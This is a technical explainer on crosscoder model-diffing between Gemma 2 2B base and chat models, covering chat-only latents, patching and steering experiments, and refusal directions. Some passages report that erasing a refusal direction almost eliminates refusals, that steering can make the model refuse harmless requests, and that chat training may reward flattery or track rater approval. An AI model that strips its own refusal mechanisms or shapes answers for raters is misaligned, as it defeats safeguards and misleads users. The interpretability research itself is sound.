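They scored the 3,176 chat-only latents of the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest norm scores, then ordered each set by Latent Scaling ratios, from least to most present in the base model. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling had significantly lower scores. The BatchTopK latents had roughly equal scores throughout. Among latents that neither artifact had affected much, the two crosscoders had similar scores.

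The L1 crosscoder evidently finds readable latents too, but its chat-only class mixes them with many that are hard to describe.

The artifacts may not be the direct cause of the low scores. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with high error ratios also fire much more often, and a latent that fires in many unrelated contexts is hard to summarize in a sentence. The BatchTopK crosscoder lacks both patterns, so we can't use it to tell whether the artifacts or the frequent firing lowers the scores. Comparing L1 latents that fire equally often but have different error ratios would help answer this.

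The BatchTopK result is also weak evidence about the chat-only latents in particular, because only 134 of its 3,176 latents are chat-only. The flat scores show that a high ratio doesn't make a BatchTopK latent harder to describe, but the evidence that chat-only latents are interpretable comes mainly from the descriptions written by hand.

The 15 latents described are not a random sample, but they include at least seven of the eleven with the highest norm scores, so they aren't simply the most attractive cases from the whole dictionary. If readable latents were rare in the chat-only class, so many of them would be unlikely to appear at the top of the ranking.

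### Refusal

Four of the latents concern refusal. One responds to dangerous requests, one to stereotypes and one to sensitive topics, while the fourth fires when the model has just refused.

Of the first two latents, 70149 responds strongly to the bomb question and 20384 does not respond to it at all. Latent 20384 does activate on a remark about French people and on a second prompt about stereotypes, where its activation is 53.5. A single latent for "the model should refuse" would have fired on both kinds of prompt, so at this layer the crosscoder represents at least some reasons for refusing separately. In a steering experiment, each latent's direction also made the model refuse a harmless request, but on different grounds.

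"Stereotypes" is a loose label for latent 20384. The prompt "I really don't like french people!" expresses dislike of French people but attributes no trait to them and doesn't ask the model to do anything, so "hostility towards a group" would fit it better. Testing the latent on a neutral question about a stereotype and on an insult aimed at one named person would help to choose between the labels. The paper's summary table and figures are inconsistent about this latent, and the label here follows the figures, which show the prompts.

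The latent for refusals that have already happened is different because it depends on the model's own words as well as the user's. It has some use in a chat model because the sentences after a refusal usually give a reason or offer an alternative, and they have to be consistent with the refusal.

### What the user wants

At least eight of the 15 latents respond to something in the user's message that should shape the answer. One is the latent for summaries, and another fires on requests to rewrite or paraphrase a text (54087). Two concern the length of the answer, two react to false statements, one fires when the request lacks necessary information (58070), and one fires after a joke (50586).

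Of the two latents for response size, latent 4622 is labeled "detail", but it responds almost as strongly to a request for a "lengthy" recipe as to one for a "detailed" recipe, and its activation falls to zero for a single sentence. These results fit the label "long answer" just as well. A request for many details in very few words would distinguish the two labels. Minder and colleagues describe latent 69447 as measuring the requested length, but its activation is highest for a request for a paragraph, which is a middle length. It therefore can't act as a simple scale, because a weak activation could mean either a shorter answer or a longer one. The model would need other latents to distinguish these cases.

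Of the two latents for false information, 14350 fires on the user's incorrect statement, and 62019 fires more strongly on the template tokens around it. The first may detect the error in the message, and the second may make that information available where the answer begins. Nobody has shown that one latent affects the other, and because both come from the same layer, any connection would have to run through earlier or later layers.

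The two results on the Eiffel Tower prompts in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* could also come from a latent that responds to surprising continuations rather than to falsehood. "Texas" is both false and very unexpected after "The Eiffel tower is in". A true but surprising statement would be a better test. Paris, Texas, has a replica of the tower, so a prompt that says so should activate a latent for surprise but not one for falsehood.

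Most of these representations are much less useful to a base model. If a web page contains an instruction to summarize a passage, the text after the passage may be a summary, or it may be the next exercise on a worksheet. The chat model has to treat the instruction as addressed to it and retain it until the end of the passage.

### The assistant's role and its limits

Latent 2138 responds to questions about personal experiences, emotions and preferences, and most strongly when they are about Gemma itself. Asking when "people" are scared still activates it more than a quarter as strongly as asking when "you" were, so it seems to respond to questions about emotion in general, not only those about the model.

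The two examples differ both in the word "you" and in who is meant. In a story where one character asks another "When were you scared?", "you" would still appear but would refer to someone else. If the latent fired just as strongly on that story, "questions addressed to someone" would be a better label than "questions about the model".

Latent 6583 fires when the model lacks access to the information it needs to answer. The evidence for this latent is the best controlled of the group. Both questions about gold contain the phrase "the current Gold price", so neither the topic nor the word "current" can account for the result. One question asks for a figure that changes daily, while the other asks for an explanation that a model can learn from old text. A second pair of questions supports this interpretation. The latent reached 46.4 on a question about how the Giants had played the day before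 and zero on "Who are the Giants?"

The L1 crosscoder has similar latents, and these four pass the test for being chat-specific:

- Latent 68066 fires on questions about Gemma and on requests for its opinions. It reached 47.7 when a user asked which philosophical issues it likes to think about.
- Latent 57717 fires when the user wants something beyond the model's knowledge or abilities. It reached 29.5 on a question about the height of an invented dinosaur, supposedly announced that day.
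- Latent 72073 fires when the model has to reinterpret or clarify a request, as when the user asks "What if I meant" something else. It fires only weakly when the user points out a mistake by the model.
- Latent 51823 fires more strongly on broad, conceptual questions than on narrow ones.

The first two match latents 2138 and 6583 in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The two crosscoders enforce sparsity differently, so the match makes it less likely that these concepts are by-products of a particular loss. However, the match is based only on labels. Comparing the latents' directions, or running the same prompts through both crosscoders, would be a stronger check.

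### A readable latent that fails the test

The L1 crosscoder's latent 51408 has one of the clearest contrasts in the table. It fires when a user asks for the model's view of war, but not when the user asks for its view of flowers. Minder and colleagues interpret it as a response to sensitive topics that call for a balanced answer. It is chat-only by its norms, with a score of 0.964.

Its Latent Scaling error ratio of 0.197 is just within the limit of 0.2, but its reconstruction ratio of 0.59 is above the limit of 0.5. This suggests Latent Decoupling, so the latent doesn't count as chat-specific. It isn't counted as false either, because the reconstruction ratio is just below the 0.6 cut-off for that. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the ratios are not particularly low, and include the latent because they found it interesting and had come across it early in their analysis.

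The result is plausible because people write about war and flowers very differently, so a base model has to recognise contentious subjects to predict text about them. Chat training may have changed how the model uses this recognition. Comparing prompts can show what makes a latent fire, but the prompts for latent 51408 would have given a clean result whether or not the base model had the concept.

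### Many of the latents fire on template tokens

In the example from Minder and colleagues, the latent for summaries fires about 80 words after the instruction to summarize, at the end of the paragraph. The highlighted token is in the template, where it marks the model as the next speaker.

For about 40% of the chat-only latents, template tokens account for more than half of the firings. That is about 54 of the 134 BatchTopK latents. Template tokens are a small part of the text. An exchange with a 50-token question and a 200-token answer would contain about ten of them, or roughly 4%, and the web pages in the training data contain none.

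The share varies widely among the individual latents:

| Latent | Crosscoder | Share of firings on template tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 57717: limits of knowledge | L1 | 93% |
| 4622: detail | BatchTopK | 93% |
| 72073: reinterpreted requests | L1 | 92% |
| 51823: broad questions | L1 | 85% |
| 68066: questions about Gemma | L1 | 72% |
| 50586: jokes | BatchTopK | 68% |
| 54087: rewriting | BatchTopK | 59% |
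| 10925: summaries | BatchTopK | 50% |
| 62019: false information | BatchTopK | 48% |
| 69447: requested length | BatchTopK | 40% |
| 6583: limits of knowledge | BatchTopK | 39% |
| 58070: missing information | BatchTopK | 25% |
| 51408: sensitive topics | L1 | 20% |

One explanation is that an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. At the word "Summarize", the model has not yet processed the text it will have to summarize, or any condition the user adds at the end. It first has the complete request at the template tokens that close the user's turn and open its own, just before it generates the first word of its answer. These tokens are also the same in every conversation, so training can give them a fixed function.

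Minder and colleagues take the 40% as a sign that template tokens help shape chat behaviour, and cite earlier studies in which such tokens structured the dialogue and stored a summary of it. They also cite concurrent work by Chak Tou Leong and colleagues, who found that a model's ability to refuse relies on information gathered in the template tokens. That fits the latents for refusal and for the user's wishes, since a model needs to work out both before it starts to answer.

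Latents that fire on the template may also pass the test for being chat-specific more easily. The base model was not trained to gather information about a request on these tokens. If it represents "someone wants a summary" only on the request itself, its activations on the template will contain little of that concept, and a latent that fires mainly there will get low ratios. Minder and colleagues observe that most latents with low ratios fire mainly on template tokens. In the L1 crosscoder, the four chat-specific examples have template shares of 72% or more, while 51408, which fails the test, has the lowest share in the table. The pattern can't be as strong in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where nearly all the chat-only latents pass but only about 40% fire mainly on the template.

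For latents like these, a low ratio could therefore mean that chat training led the model to represent a concept at new token positions. One could check this by looking for the same direction in the base model's activations on the user's words, not only on the tokens where the latent fires.

### What the list implies about chat training

In the first version of their paper, Minder and colleagues predicted that fine-tuning would mainly change a model's persona, its skills in following instructions and replying to users, and other task-specific skills. The latents' descriptions fit this prediction well. Apart from refusal, they mostly concern what the user has asked for and what the assistant is or can know. None of the described latents represents a new fact about the world or a new academic subject. However, the fit is not entirely independent evidence, because the people who made the prediction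 also wrote the labels.

The list covers only layer 13 of 26, and some parts of the persona seem to form later. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes an experiment in which the team gradually replaced the base model's layers with the chat model's. By the time half the layers had been replaced, the mixed model had begun to follow instructions. Its early answers to a question about who had trained it named OpenAI's ChatGPT, and they correctly named Google's Gemma only once the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25. A crosscoder trained at layer 13 might therefore find a latent for "I am an assistant" but none for "I am Gemma".

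None of the labels describes a latent that predicts how someone will judge the answer, though such a latent would not be surprising. Chat training commonly includes a stage that rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, or that a second model predicts they will rate highly. A model could do well at this by representing what the user wants or what a rater will approve of. These differ when raters prefer flattery or confident mistakes.

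The absence of such a label is weak evidence, because only 15 of the 134 latents have published descriptions. Those 15 were chosen by hand, and all 134 come from one layer of one small model. The other 119 could include a latent of this kind. Such a latent might also exist but not be chat-only. A base model is trained on product reviews, marked essays and arguments in comment sections, so it may already represent how people judge a piece of writing, and chat training could have reused that concept.

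Some of the labelled latents might already represent what raters prefer. Latent 51408 could represent "this topic is sensitive" or "raters dislike one-sided answers here", and either way it would fire on war and not on flowers. The false-information latent is ambiguous in the same way if raters mark down answers that accept the user's mistake. The prompts in the table cannot separate these readings because they vary the user's message and end where the answer would begin.

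A better test would keep the question fixed and vary whether the answer will be judged. One prompt could say that a strict examiner will grade the answer, and another that nobody will read it. A third should mention an examiner who has nothing to do with the answer, to check whether the latent is only responding to the word "examiner". A latent that predicts judgement should activate on the first prompt but not the third, whatever the question is about.

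The prompts should also include answers, since the answers are what get judged. An experimenter could pair the same question with a good answer in one prompt and a careless answer in another, then compare the latents' activations on the template token that closes the model's turn. If the same latent separated good answers from bad ones in cookery, history and programming, it might represent a general prediction of quality.

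The experimenter would still need to separate quality from approval. Suppose a user insists that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. One answer agrees and compliments the user's knowledge, while the other says bluntly that the tower is in Paris. A latent that tracks correctness should respond more strongly to the blunt answer, and one that tracks the user's approval should respond more strongly to the flattering one. A latent that predicts the verdict of paid raters is harder to identify, because raters might prefer either answer. The experimenter would need to know which answers the raters in Gemma's training preferred.

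## Whether the latents drive chat behaviour

A latent can fire on the prompts its label describes and still have no effect on what the model writes, because the later layers may not use its direction. Minder and colleagues tested for effects with patching and steering. For patching, they added large groups of latents to the base model's activations and checked whether the chat model's later layers then made predictions closer to the chat model's usual ones. For steering, they added single latents to the chat model's own activations and read the responses.

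### The patching experiment

The experiment builds a hybrid from the lower layers of the base model and the upper layers of the chat model. For a chosen set of latents $S$, it goes as follows:

1. The experimenters run both models on the same conversation and collect their layer-13 activations at every token.
2. The crosscoder computes its firing strengths from each pair of activations.
3. The experimenters take the base activation and add the chat directions of the latents in $S$, each multiplied by its firing strength:

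$$\mathbf{h}_S = \sum_{j \in S} f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} + \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}$$

4. They put this vector in place of the chat model's own activation and run the chat model's remaining 12 layers, which produce a prediction of the next token.
5. They compare that prediction with the one the unaltered chat model makes.

A prediction is a list of probabilities, one for every possible next token. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one such list is from another. If the hybrid gives token $t$ the probability $\hat{p}(t)$ and the true chat model gives it $p(t)$, the divergence is

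$$D = \sum_t \hat{p}(t)\,\log\frac{\hat{p}(t)}{p(t)}$$

It is zero when the two lists are identical, and it grows fastest when the hybrid gives high probability to tokens that have very low probability under the chat model.

An improvement looks larger as a percentage of recovered divergence than it does when measured in probabilities, because for small differences in probability, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the hybrid gives each 0.5. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. If adding some latents moves the hybrid to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence falls by 87%, to about 0.03, but the error in the probabilities falls by only two thirds, from 0.3 to 0.1.

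Minder and colleagues also ran three baselines. "None" uses the base activation with nothing added. "All" replaces the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's and keeps the base model's reconstruction error. "Error" does the opposite, keeping the base reconstruction and replacing the base error with the chat error. The toy crosscoder from the start, with its two latents and activations of two numbers, gives these vectors:

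| Baseline | How to build it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | base activation | (0.5, 2.1) |
| All | chat reconstruction (3.0, 2.0) plus base error (0.05, 0.1) | (3.05, 2.1) |
| Error | base reconstruction (0.45, 2.0) plus chat error (0.1, 0) | (0.55, 2.0) |
| True chat activation | | (3.1, 2.0) |

The published formula for $\mathbf{h}_S$ doesn't quite fit the "All" baseline. Latent A contributes 2 to the second coordinate in both models, so adding its chat contribution to a base activation that already contains it would give 4.1, not 2.1. The formula fits the baseline only if the experimenters also subtract each latent's base contribution (and exchange the constant offsets). This matters little for chat-only latents, because their base directions are short or absent. It could matter for the BatchTopK crosscoder, where the experiment also uses many latents with longer base directions.

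### How much of the gap the latents close

The main test used 512 conversations, with user requests from a public dataset by Ning Ding and colleagues and responses from the Gemma chat model. Every hybrid predicted each token of these existing responses in turn, rather than generating its own.

With nothing added, the divergence was more than three times as large on the first nine tokens measured as over whole responses. This agrees with earlier work by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, who found that chat models differ from their base models mostly in the first few tokens of a response. The difference is concentrated there because the opening words determine whether the response will be an answer, a refusal or something else, and given those words, even a base model can predict the rest fairly well.

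Adding all latents closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% on the first nine tokens, with almost identical figures for the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders. The L1 crosscoder therefore captures about as much of what matters for chat behaviour as the BatchTopK crosscoder, but it divides this content poorly among its latents, and most of its chat-only labels are wrong.

To test whether the labels identify the latents that drive chat behaviour, Minder and colleagues again took the 3,176 chat-only latents of the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest norm scores. They ranked each set from most to least chat-specific in two ways, and for each ranking they patched in the top and bottom halves separately. The first ranking used the norm score. The second added up each latent's ranks on the error ratio and the reconstruction ratio from Latent Scaling, which tests how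 far a latent is present in the base model's activations.

| Crosscoder and ranking | Result on the first nine tokens |
|---|---|
| BatchTopK, norm score | top half closes 50% of the gap, bottom half 6% |
| L1, norm score | bottom half does better than top half |
| L1, Latent Scaling | top half does better and nearly matches the BatchTopK top half |

The BatchTopK top half contains 1,588 latents, about 2% of the dictionary, and has almost two thirds of the whole dictionary's effect on these tokens. But at most 134 of the 1,588 are chat-only. The 50% result applies to latents that lean towards the chat model, and the chat-only latents by themselves could account for most of it or for little.

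Over whole responses, the two halves of the L1 crosscoder's norm ranking performed virtually the same. These latents are harder to separate by norm because all 3,176 score between 0.9 and 1, while the BatchTopK ranking also includes thousands of latents below 0.9. The narrow range can't be the whole explanation, though, because ranking the same L1 latents by Latent Scaling revealed a clear difference.

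L1 latents with high ratios tend to fire more often than those with low ones, so the top half by Latent Scaling probably contains the rarer latents. More frequent firing therefore doesn't seem to explain why that half is more effective, either.

Latent Scaling succeeds partly because of how the experiment is designed. Suppose a concept has strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.8 in the base model, where other latents reconstruct it. A chat-only latent for this concept has no base direction, so patching it in raises the total to 1.8. The activation was 0.2 too low before the patch and is 0.8 too high after it. A latent with a high ratio can thus do badly because the base activation already contains its concept, even if that concept is very important to chat behaviour. The "All" baseline avoids this problem because it also removes the other latents' base contributions. The experiment does show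 that the missing content affects the predictions, which Latent Scaling alone cannot establish.

Minder and colleagues repeated the test for the L1 crosscoder on 700,000 tokens of logged chatbot conversations and found the same trends. The larger sample gave more precise estimates, but other models had written the responses, so the text was less typical of Gemma.

### The part that the dictionary misses

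Over whole responses, the "Error" baseline closed slightly more of the gap than "All" for both crosscoders. The parts of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct therefore account for at least as much of the behavioural difference as the parts it reconstructs.

The BatchTopK crosscoder's reconstruction error has a large effect on chat behaviour, even though it contains only 13% of the variance in the chat model's activations on held-out text. The L1 penalty, which shrinks reconstructions, is unlikely to be the cause, because the BatchTopK crosscoder gives the same result without it. Joshua Engels and colleagues had already found that the reconstruction errors of ordinary SAEs affect a model's behaviour.

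"All" and "Error" each close more than half of the gap, so the two percentages add up to more than 100% and cannot be shares of a total. Either one may bring the activation close enough for the upper layers to make many of the same predictions. The 59% result therefore does not mean that the latents explain 59% of chat behaviour and something else explains the other 41%.

The order reverses on the first nine tokens, where "Error" does more than twice as badly as "All". Minder and colleagues conclude that their crosscoders capture the start of a response well but longer stretches of text poorly. A list of chat-only latents is therefore more informative about whether the model will refuse, or whether it has recognised a request for a summary, than about how it writes later paragraphs. Minder and colleagues count the importance of the error among the main limitations of their work.

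### Patching only the template tokens

For 67% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder, at least a third of firings occur on template tokens. To test whether these tokens matter as much as this suggests, Minder and colleagues built another hybrid that uses the chat model's full activation on every template token and the base model's activation everywhere else.

Patching at the template tokens left a divergence of 0.239 over whole responses and 0.507 on the first nine tokens. This matched or slightly beat patching in the more chat-specific half of the latents at every token. Divergence on the first nine tokens was about twice that over whole responses, compared with more than three times when nothing was patched in. The template tokens therefore help most at the start of the response, though a considerable gap remains there too.

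The nine tokens are the second to the tenth of the response, because including the first would give this hybrid an unfair advantage. The model predicts the first token at the last template token, where the hybrid has the true chat activation, so the divergence is almost zero. Each later prediction starts from a base activation, but the template can still influence it through attention, the mechanism by which a layer draws on information from earlier tokens. The chat model's upper layers can use whatever the lower layers stored at the template tokens.

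This finding supports the idea that the template tokens hold a summary of what the user wants, but it may have a simpler explanation. The base model was never trained on the template, so its activations there may be unlike anything the chat model's upper layers normally receive. Restoring the chat activations would then help by repairing the format, whatever the user had asked. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by copying in template activations from a different conversation, which would restore the format but carry the wrong request.

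The test also replaces the entire activation on these tokens, including the reconstruction error and thousands of shared latents. It shows where much of the chat behaviour is concentrated, but not that the chat-only latents firing there cause it.

### Where the hybrid gets its information

In the patching experiment, the chat model supplies both the upper layers and much of the information in the patch, so the result does not show that adding a few directions turns a base model into a chat model.

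Each latent's firing strength depends on both models' activations, so calculating the patch requires running the chat model on the same text. Suppose a user asks for today's gold price. If the chat model's lower layers encode that the question requires a current figure, the encoder can detect this in the chat activation, and the patch then adds this information to the base activation, even if the base model has not computed it.

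The percentages cover only the part of the difference between the two models that comes from the lower 14 layers. Every condition, including the "None" baseline, uses the chat model's upper 12 layers, so the comparison leaves out anything that chat training changed there. The baseline may therefore already behave partly like a chat model.

When the chat model's upper layers receive a base activation, adding latents that are missing from it brings their predictions much closer to normal. This is good evidence that the upper layers use these latents, as a group. To show that the directions could make a base model behave like a chat model, an experimenter would have to add them to the base model, run the base model's own upper layers and set the firing strengths without using the chat model.

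The experiment also tested latents in groups of 1,588. A group can have a large effect even if many of its latents have none, so the experiment doesn't confirm the individual published labels.

### Steering with two refusal latents

The steering experiment does test individual latents. Minder and colleagues asked the Gemma chat model "How do I make cheese?" and added one latent's chat direction to its layer-13 activations:

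$$\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{chat}} \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_i^{\text{chat}} + \alpha\, f_j^{\max}\, \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Here $i$ is an input token, $f_j^{\max}$ is the highest activation of latent $j$ on held-out web pages and conversations, and $\alpha$ sets the intensity. These latents fire mainly on user messages and template tokens, so the experimenters changed only the input and then let the model write its response.

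With latent 70149, which responds to dangerous requests, the model wrote that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home because the process is complex and requires safety precautions. With latent 20384, which responds to stereotypes, it wrote that stereotypes are harmful and that people should not be reduced to them. In both responses, the model then discussed how to make cheese.

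Minder and colleagues describe both as refusals and suggest that the model can repair itself after such a disturbance. The printed part of the second response is closer to a lecture than a refusal, because it contains no statement that the model won't answer. The model may also have returned to cheese simply because the experimenters did not steer the response tokens, so its own words could gradually outweigh the altered input.

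Other work on the same chat model makes the match between the latent and the model's stated reason for refusing more credible. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* used an ordinary SAE and three prompts that the model normally answers but that are close to ones it would refuse. Adding a latent for infectious disease to a prompt about a laboratory experiment made the model refuse, and the reason it gave fitted the latent. That SAE involved no comparison with a base model, so a latent doesn't have to be chat-only to have this effect. A direction for a topic might be enough, with the rest of the model producing the refusal.

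*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a larger scale. Andy Arditi and colleagues had earlier argued that a single direction controls refusal. The 2026 paper compares eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance and finds a distinct direction for each. Steering along any of them gives nearly the same trade-off between refusing requests the model should refuse and refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changes how the model refuses, which fits the two cheese responses well.

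The steering test is weak evidence about the two latents themselves. It consists of one prompt and one published response per latent, and the experimenters chose the intensities by trial. Latent 70149 needed an $\alpha$ of 1, but latent 20384 worked best at 5, which means adding five times its strongest recorded activation to every token of the input. That is far outside the model's normal range. The published test includes no comparison with a random direction of the same length, so it doesn't show how often any change this large would disrupt the response. However, a random direction would be unlikely to produce a warning about stereotypes, and the match in content is the most convincing part of the result.

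Steering can show that a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it. One way to test reliance would be to remove latent 70149's contribution when a user asks how to build a bomb and count how often the model still refuses. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also finds a small core of refusal latents that the different categories share, so the model might well refuse just as often and give a different reason.

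## Whether chat-only latents are new concepts or old ones used in new contexts

Latent 70149 activates when a user asks how to build a bomb, passes the Latent Scaling test, and can make Gemma refuse to explain how to make cheese. Chat training may have created this representation of dangerous requests. Alternatively, the base model may already have used it for text such as crime novels or safety warnings, and chat training may only have made the same direction active on users' questions.

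The difference matters for tracing where a behaviour came from. If the concept is new, the model learned it from the chat-training data. If it is old, the model learned most of its associations with the concept from the original training text, and the concept may have effects in contexts that chat training didn't cover.

### Why Latent Scaling leaves the question open

Latent Scaling uses only the tokens on which a latent fires. Suppose a latent fires on 100 tokens in users' questions, where the base activations contain nothing along its direction, but the base model uses that direction at full strength on 5,000 tokens in novels. The latent's ratio is still zero, the lowest possible.

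Even a crosscoder without the L1 artifacts can't separate new concepts from old ones used in new contexts. In the 100-token example used earlier for Latent Decoupling, the best dictionary for a human reader had a chat-only latent for the 30 tokens on which only the chat model represented the concept. That latent is correct by the crosscoder's standard and would pass Latent Scaling, yet the base model represents the same concept on the other 70 tokens. BatchTopK favours this solution, so it can remove false chat-only latents and still leave reused concepts among the rest.

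Most earlier research suggests that fine-tuning reuses old concepts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) summarizes this research as showing that fine-tuning mainly modulates existing capabilities and seldom creates new ones. Minder and colleagues cite many of the same studies but consider the evidence inconclusive, because much of it comes from a single circuit or a toy model.

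### Pairs of latents that point the same way

The L1 crosscoder has 109 pairs of nearly identical chat-only and base-only latents. These pairs are the most direct evidence from a crosscoder that some chat-only latents are old concepts used in new contexts. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so chance can't explain the pairs.

Latent Decoupling can produce such a pair when both models represent a concept on the same tokens. A pair can also arise when the models encode a concept the same way but use it on different texts. To distinguish these cases, Minder and colleagues measured how often the two latents in a pair fire together.

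Their divergence score starts from $A$, the highest firing strength that either latent reaches on the training text, scaled by its decoder norms. A firing counts as high if it is above $0.7A$ and as low if it is below $0.3A$. On held-out text, the score is then

$$\text{divergence} = \frac{\text{tokens with one latent high and the other low}}{\text{tokens with at least one latent high}}$$

If $A$ is 60, an activation above 42 is high and one below 18 is low. Suppose there are 100 tokens on which at least one of the two latents is high. On 50 of them, the chat-only latent is high and its partner is low, and on 20 the reverse is true. On the remaining 30, neither is low. The divergence is (50 + 20) / 100 = 0.7.

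In about 60% of the pairs (some 65), the two latents fire mainly in different contexts. A few pairs have scores close to 1, while others overlap a good deal. Minder and colleagues conclude that Latent Decoupling occurs, and that the two models also encode some concepts identically but use them differently.

The score probably overstates the second effect, because both latents in a pair share one value of $A$. If the chat-only latent reaches 60 and the base-only latent never exceeds 15, the base-only latent always counts as low, and the divergence is 1 even if the two fire on exactly the same tokens. A concept that is merely weaker in the base model would then look like one that the models use in different contexts.

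The pairs also involve at most 109 of the 3,176 chat-only latents, or 3.4%. Reuse could be more common than this, because the search covered only base-only partners. If both models represent a concept in novels and the chat model also represents it in conversations, the natural partner for the chat-only latent is a shared latent, which the search would have missed.

Even a wider search found no such pairs in the BatchTopK crosscoder, which is also evidence that its chat-only latents represent new concepts. If the base model used a chat-only latent's direction on other texts, another latent should be needed to reconstruct that use, and it should point in almost the same direction.

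The search could have missed such a partner because it left out latents with scores between 0.6 and 0.9, and the chat model's larger activations push some shared latents into that range. It is also odd that no pair survived, since one latent cannot represent a concept on different tokens in the two models. If the roughly 65 pairs really do fire in different contexts, each should need two latents in any crosscoder. Either BatchTopK's bias towards shared latents kept the crosscoder from learning these pairs, or their contexts differed less than the divergence score suggests.

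### A crosscoder that lets the firing differ

The tied crosscoder is a design meant to show reuse directly. The GitHub user aranguri, in *Tied Crosscoder*, published code for it, based on the code of the 2024 Gemma replication. The dictionary consists of groups, each with a shared part, a base part and a chat part. Every part has its own firing strength, but the whole group has only one direction per model:

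$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j \left(f_j^{\text{shared}} + f_j^{\text{base}}\right)\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j \left(f_j^{\text{shared}} + f_j^{\text{chat}}\right)\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$$

In a group for refusal, the shared part could activate on a story about a bank clerk who turns down a loan, and the chat part on a user's question about weapons. The old and new uses would stay linked because they have the same chat direction.

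The sparsity penalty has an extra weight $\eta$ on the two separate parts:

$$\sum_j f_j^{\text{shared}}\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right) + \eta\left(f_j^{\text{base}}\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + f_j^{\text{chat}}\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

With $\eta = 1$, firing the shared part would incur the same penalty as firing the other two together, which makes Latent Decoupling possible. The developer set $\eta$ to 2 so that firing the shared part incurs a smaller penalty when both models represent the concept.

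The dictionary had 16,384 groups and was trained on the Gemma 2 2B pair, using 250 million tokens of general text and logged conversations. After training, the developer counted how often each part of a group fired and treated a high ratio of chat firings to shared firings as a sign of novelty. Most of the groups with the highest ratios clearly related to chat, such as detecting instructions, agreeing to help or writing step-by-step lists.

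Group 10615 responds when the assistant declines a request, and its chat part fires about a fifth as often as its shared part. On ordinary text, its base part also fires most strongly on refusals, in question-and-answer passages and replies to requests. The chat part of group 14643 also fires on refusals, but its base part fires on legal and medical disclaimers. The developer concludes that chat training enhances existing mechanisms and, in this case, brings together several kinds of refusal.

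The link between disclaimers and refusals could instead come from the penalty. A larger $\eta$ makes the crosscoder more likely to group unrelated concepts together, and the developer tried only one value of $\eta$.

The developer also found no group that looked wholly new, because in every group whose chat part fired, the shared part fired on more tokens. But the penalty would hide a new concept from this comparison. Suppose the chat model represents a concept with a direction of length 1, the base model lacks it, and the concept's activation is 1. Using the chat part incurs a penalty of 2 × 1 = 2. Using the shared part with a base direction of zero length gives the same reconstructions with a penalty of only 1 × (0 + 1) = 1. Training should therefore place a new concept in the shared part, where checking the groups' base norms would reveal it but counting firings would not.

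In a separate experiment, the developer changed how a model uses two familiar concepts. One copy of Gemma 2 2B learned to complete passages with the correct colour, "blue" or "green", and another learned to give the wrong one half the time. A standard crosscoder trained on the two copies found a latent exclusive to each copy, and both latents made "blue" and "green" more likely. The two latents had nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97.

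When the developer compared the colour-swapping copy with the original Gemma base model, the copy again had an exclusive latent for the two colours. A shared latent pointed in almost the same direction (similarity 0.91). Neither colour was new to the model, so a latent can look exclusive when fine-tuning has only changed the relation between two existing concepts. The change was small and artificial, but it was made in a real language model, and the developer knew what had changed.

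### Refusal before chat training

Four of the published chat-only latents concern refusal, a behavior many researchers assumed models learn only in chat training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B (whose chat version is called Vicuna). They gave each model 100 harmful requests and counted responses that began with a phrase such as "I cannot" as refusals. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both kinds refused 3% of harmless requests.

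The base models already refused selectively, but this doesn't show that they used the same internal direction as the chat models. To test that, the team used a method from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024), which had found such a direction in 13 chat models. The method subtracts a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. An experimenter can then add the resulting direction to the activations, or erase it by removing the part of each activation that lies along it.

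Adding a refusal direction from either the base or the chat version made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and it made them refuse harmless ones too. In the base versions of Qwen and Gemma, erasing the refusal direction almost eliminated refusals. Erasure is the better evidence because it shows that the base model relied on that direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* identifies several distinct directions that all produce refusals, so a direction that causes refusals when added may not be the one a model normally uses.

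The results were different for LLaMA 1, where adding a direction still caused refusals but erasing it did not stop the base model from refusing. Erasing Vicuna's own direction stopped it from refusing, but erasing the base model's direction from Vicuna did not. The base model's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralising. Kissane and colleagues suspect that chat training changed this model's refusal mechanism more deeply, though LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which might explain the results.

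LLaMA 1's training text predates ChatGPT. The text for the newer base models may include ChatGPT's refusals, and their developers may have filtered it or added synthetic examples. This could explain why their base and chat versions agree so well. Pythia 12B, a base model whose training text also predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests in a later check. With a prompt that introduced a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often by claiming not to understand. Contamination affects where a base model learned the concept of refusal, but if the model had the concept before chat training, the chat model is still reusing it.

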